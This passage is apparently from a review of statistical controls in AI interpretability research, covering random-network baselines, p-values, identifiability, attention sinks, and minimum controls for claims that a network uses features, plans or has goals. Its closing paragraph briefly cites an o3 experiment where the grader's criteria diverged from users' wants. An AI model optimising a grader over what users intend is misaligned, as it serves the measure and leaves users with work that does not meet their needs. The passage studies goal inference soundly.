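The paper's appendix applies the test to three probing tasks, using 100 random networks for each. For sentiment, the researchers averaged BERT's activations over each of 1,000 film-review sentences. The probes beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but none was significantly better than the probes on random networks. At a significance threshold of 0.05, this means at least 5 of the 100 random networks scored as high as the trained one at each layer. However, the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers.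 With only 1,000 sentences, each accuracy is uncertain by more than a percentage point, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

For parts of speech, the researchers used 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers passed, and the probes' advantage over the random networks was much smaller than their advantage over always guessing the most common tag. The paper recommends reporting the advantage over the random networks.

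### Small p-values and small effects

The third task, predicting coordinates from place names in Pythia-160m, shows why a p-value is not enough. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, and by the last layers the trained network scored about 25 standard deviations above them, yet the paper describes the improvement as slight. Random networks of the same shape often score almost the same as each other, so a small gain can be many standard deviations. If their R² had a standard deviation of 0.002, a gain of 0.05 would be 25 standard deviations.

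Once the trained network beats every random one, the p-value depends only on the number of random networks. It is 0.048 with 20 of them, 0.0099 with 100 and 0.001 with 999, whether the gain in R² is 0.05 or 0.5. Researchers therefore need to report the gain itself, preferably as a share of the headroom.

Even the gain over random blocks can be misleading here, because those blocks lose some of the information in the embeddings. A block that simply passed the embeddings on would have beaten them by about 0.07 without computing anything about geography. The paper suggests that the trained layers gradually build a more coherent representation of space, but showing this would require the layers to improve on the embeddings.

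The test also uses only one trained network. It can show that this network differs from random ones, but several networks trained from different seeds are needed to show that training usually has the same effect.

### Queries, explanations and errors

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* considers the comparison with random networks a low bar. It proposes a broader framework in which an explanation is a simpler model that stands in for the network. The researcher has to specify three things:

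- the queries, which are the questions the explanation should answer, and how much each one counts,
- the admissible explanations, such as all linear probes or all circuits,
- the error measure, which compares the explanation's answers with the network's behaviour.

The quality of an explanation e is its average error,

L(e) = E[D(network's answer to q, e's answer to q)],

where q is a query and D is the error measure. For a probe, the queries ask for labels given activations. For interchange interventions, the queries are swaps, the error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and IIA is 1 − L.

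The paper then distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can fail:

- **Estimation error.** The result depends on a small sample, a particular seed or uncorrected multiple tests, as with the salmon.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best admissible explanation fits poorly, as when researchers used linear probes for black and white discs in Othello-GPT.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit equally well, as in the tiny XOR networks.
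- **Mismatch with the claim.** The researcher measures one thing and claims another, for example by treating a decodable property as one the network computes.

Neither ordinary statistics nor a comparison with random networks solves non-identifiability, which the paper considers the deepest problem.

### When several explanations fit

An interpretability task is identifiable if exactly one admissible explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences the researcher has agreed to ignore. The paper gives a small example of a task that isn't identifiable. A network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two units, A and B. It outputs 1 if either unit is 1, so the output always equals X.

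Suppose we test a circuit by setting everything outside it to zero. The circuits with only A, only B, and both all reproduce every output. If we prefer the smallest circuit, we still have to choose between A and B, which play identical roles.

More queries resolve this. If X is 0 and we force B to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only A predicts 0 because it doesn't include B. Forcing A to 1 rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. If X is 0 half the time and we equally weight ordinary runs, runs with A forced to 1, and runs with B forced to 1, each one-unit circuit has an average error of 1/6, while the circuit with both units has zero error.

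Comparing the network with random ones would not have helped. The circuit with only A would beat circuits from nearly all random networks, even though it leaves out half the mechanism. Adding queries can reduce the number of perfect explanations but never increase it. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

The paper calls this example overdetermination because each unit is sufficient by itself. With probes and sparse autoencoders, the more common problem is underspecification, where many models fit the same data. Limiting the admissible explanations more strictly can help with underspecification, but overdetermination requires more varied interventions.

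### Disagreements about the framework

The paper replies to five other views, with mixed success. Some researchers think that better methods will solve these problems without a general statistical framework. The paper answers that most of the improvements so far, such as limits on probe size and random baselines, are statistical remedies under other names. This is largely true of probes, but the biggest advance on Othello-GPT came from a better hypothesis, that the network represents "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. Researchers would not have arrived at that hypothesis by using a null model.

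Realists believe that a network implements one particular algorithm and that researchers should look for it. The paper replies that they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. This reply is convincing, and it doesn't refute realism. In the two-unit example, the richer queries do single out the true mechanism.

Others would use simplicity to choose between equally good explanations. The paper points out that simplicity cannot decide between A and B, which are exactly symmetric. Such symmetry is probably rare in large networks, so the example can be criticised as artificial. A stronger argument from the same example is that the simplest circuits are both wrong, because the network has two pathways.

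The paper cites Bordt and colleagues, who treat explanations as descriptive statistics of a function, without causal assumptions. It accepts this view for observations but argues that claims about what a component does concern interventions. That seems right, so someone who claims only that a property is decodable doesn't need the causal part of the framework.

Finally, engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful. The paper warns that a usefulness benchmark without a null can also produce false positives, but a random network is often the wrong null for an engineer. Someone who wants to detect a user's age needs to know whether a probe beats a simple text classifier, but doesn't need to know whether training produced the information.

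The framework requires researchers to disclose their choice of queries, but it does not prevent them from choosing queries that favour their preferred explanation. The paper also excludes exploratory work, studies of what people understand, and systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. The last exclusion could matter for lie detectors, because nobody can specify in advance all the conversations a deployed chatbot will have.

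### Objections to random-weight controls

One objection is that random networks compute something too. Heap and colleagues concede that a sparse autoencoder trained on a random transformer may faithfully describe a simple computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of the input. The autoencoder therefore need not have invented the features, but this does not show that the network learned them. The trained network may still depend on the features even if it did not learn them, as the experiments with reset layers show.

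The difference in scale is a more serious problem, because a trained network may differ from the step-0 network only in ways that come from the size of its weights. Re-randomising the trained weights only partly solves this. It preserves the mean and variance of each matrix but not how unevenly the matrix stretches different directions. Engineers also chose the original scale to keep signals stable in a random network, so signals may be less stable in a random network at the trained scale. A finding is therefore much safer if the trained network beats both kinds of random network than if it beats only one.

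Training can also strengthen a structure that was there from the start. Subtracting the random network's score gives the net change, but it does not show how much of the original structure remains, because training could have erased it and built something similar. If the structure depends on the seed, a researcher can check whether a trained network resembles its own starting weights more than those of other networks, as Li and colleagues did for token preferences. This check does not work for a pattern that every seed produces, such as the U-shaped influence of position, so a researcher has to change the starting weights or the architecture and train again.

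The main limitation of these controls is that they miss architectural effects that appear only during training. Attention sinks are a good example, because untrained heads spread their attention almost evenly. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) studies a task in which a model must output the average of the preceding tokens when it reaches a trigger token, and zero everywhere else.

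In standard attention, softmax makes the weights add up to one, so a head can output zero only by putting its weight on a token whose value vector is zero. The head cannot set the value vectors of the ordinary tokens to zero, because its output at the trigger depends on them. That leaves the first token, which carries no content. Ran-Milo proves that as the error of a one-layer model approaches zero, the weight on the first token approaches one at practically every position except the trigger. If ReLU replaces softmax, the weights need not add up to one, and the model can solve the task exactly without this attention sink. Small trained models behaved as the theory predicts.

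For models with several layers, the proof guarantees only that at least one layer has a sink at some position, and real heads do much more than this task. But the result shows how the random-weight control can mislead. The sink is absent before training, so a researcher using the control would attribute it to learning, even though any accurate one-layer softmax model must have it.

Changes to larger models support the same conclusion. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) gave the heads of a 124-million-parameter model an extra option that absorbs attention, and the first token's share fell to 0.5%. A similar option built into gpt-oss-20b receives 34% to 48% of the attention. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) reports that models whose attention output passes through an adjustable gate develop much weaker sinks during training. Some heads in the MiniMax experiments favoured the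 first token even with another option available, so the effect depends on the details of the design. Changing the architecture also alters everything the network learns afterwards, so it is hard to attribute differences between the models to a single cause.

### Why beating the null is not enough

A finding that is absent from every random network may still reveal nothing about what the trained network learned. Binder and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a common measure of similarity between two saliency maps is lowest when the maps are statistically unrelated. A method that outputs random noise therefore passes the randomisation test easily. Guided Backpropagation did worse than plain gradients on that test, but much better at identifying regions whose removal changed the classifier's output.

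*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* proposes measuring three rates for any test: how often it accepts candidates known to be empty, how often it accepts genuine ones, and how often an independent experiment confirms what it accepts. The paper applies this to a test for latents in sparse autoencoders trained on Pythia. The test accepted a latent as a detector for a particular next token if that token was more than four times as common as usual where the latent was active. It rejected all 16 null latents.

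In each of the four layers they studied, the researchers then removed the 150 latents most strongly associated with a token from the residual stream, one at a time. For 45% of the latents they could evaluate, removal hurt predictions of the latent's own token significantly more than other predictions, compared with 0.5% of other latents with similar activity. The test clearly selects useful latents, but more than half of the interpretations they evaluated had no causal support. Some of these latents may still matter, because other parts of a network can compensate for a removal.

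### Minimum controls for five claims

In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels. The lowest is that the activations contain some information about the feature, and the highest is that an explanation correctly predicts the results of new interventions. None of the levels concerns whether training produced the feature, which is a separate question because a network can use a feature it did not learn.

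For claims of learning, *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) offers a practical order of tests, developed for models of brain-wave recordings. First, the model must beat strong hand-designed features by more than the statistical uncertainty. The second test checks that its training data did not overlap with the test patients. The last step compares the model with matched random networks and shuffled labels. A claim that fails an early test does not need the later ones.

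In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) give a good example of matched controls for claims of use. They grouped features of Gemma-2-2B by concept and tried to change the model's answer to questions such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. Suppressing one state's features and amplifying another's produced the intended capital in 72.8% of 2,450 pairs. Editing random features, matched in number and layer, succeeded in 0.7%. Editing features chosen for an equally large estimated influence on the output succeeded in 4.2%, so influence alone does not explain the result. However, some of the edits changed features for the answer itself, so the success rate does not show that the model first works out the state and then its capital.

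Birardi and Paulo also describe two conditions that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set for claiming that a language model plans a rhyme. The relevant features must predict the rhyming word before the model writes it, and they must causally affect that word.

| Claim | Minimum controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A property is decodable | New examples, a control task, and a classifier that sees only simple inputs | Published recommendations, from Hewitt and Liang and from Garg |
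| Training produced it | The same analysis on at least 20 random networks, with trained embeddings if the claim concerns later layers, and a report of the gain | Published recommendations, from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and Heap and colleagues; the minimum of 20 is an inference from the p-value formula |
| The network uses it | An edit with an effect predicted in advance, matched random edits, and new inputs | Published designs, from Birardi and Paulo and *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*; requiring all three is an inference |
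| It is a plan | The controls for use, a readout before the action, an untrained network given the same recorded behaviour, and evidence that the network compares options | The early readout and causal effect are published conditions; the rest is an inference |
| It is a goal | Networks trained in the same setting with different rewards, and situations in which the possible goals require different actions | Inference |

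To claim that the data produced a structure, researchers need more than the control in the second row. They also have to vary the architecture and the training objective, since either can create structure that no untrained network has.

Whether a plan must involve comparing options depends on the definition. Bush and colleagues include evaluation in their definition of planning, so they require the comparison. It isn't required if any stored sequence of future actions counts as a plan.

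The row for goals has the least support. It rests mainly on failures, such as Claude's tendency to answer "LunarLander" for networks trained on other tasks, and on the o3 experiment, where the grader's criteria differed from what users wanted. Even a network that passes both controls may follow a rule that happens to fit the rewards and situations tested. This becomes less likely as one proposed goal predicts the network's actions, and its rivals do not, in a wider variety of situations.
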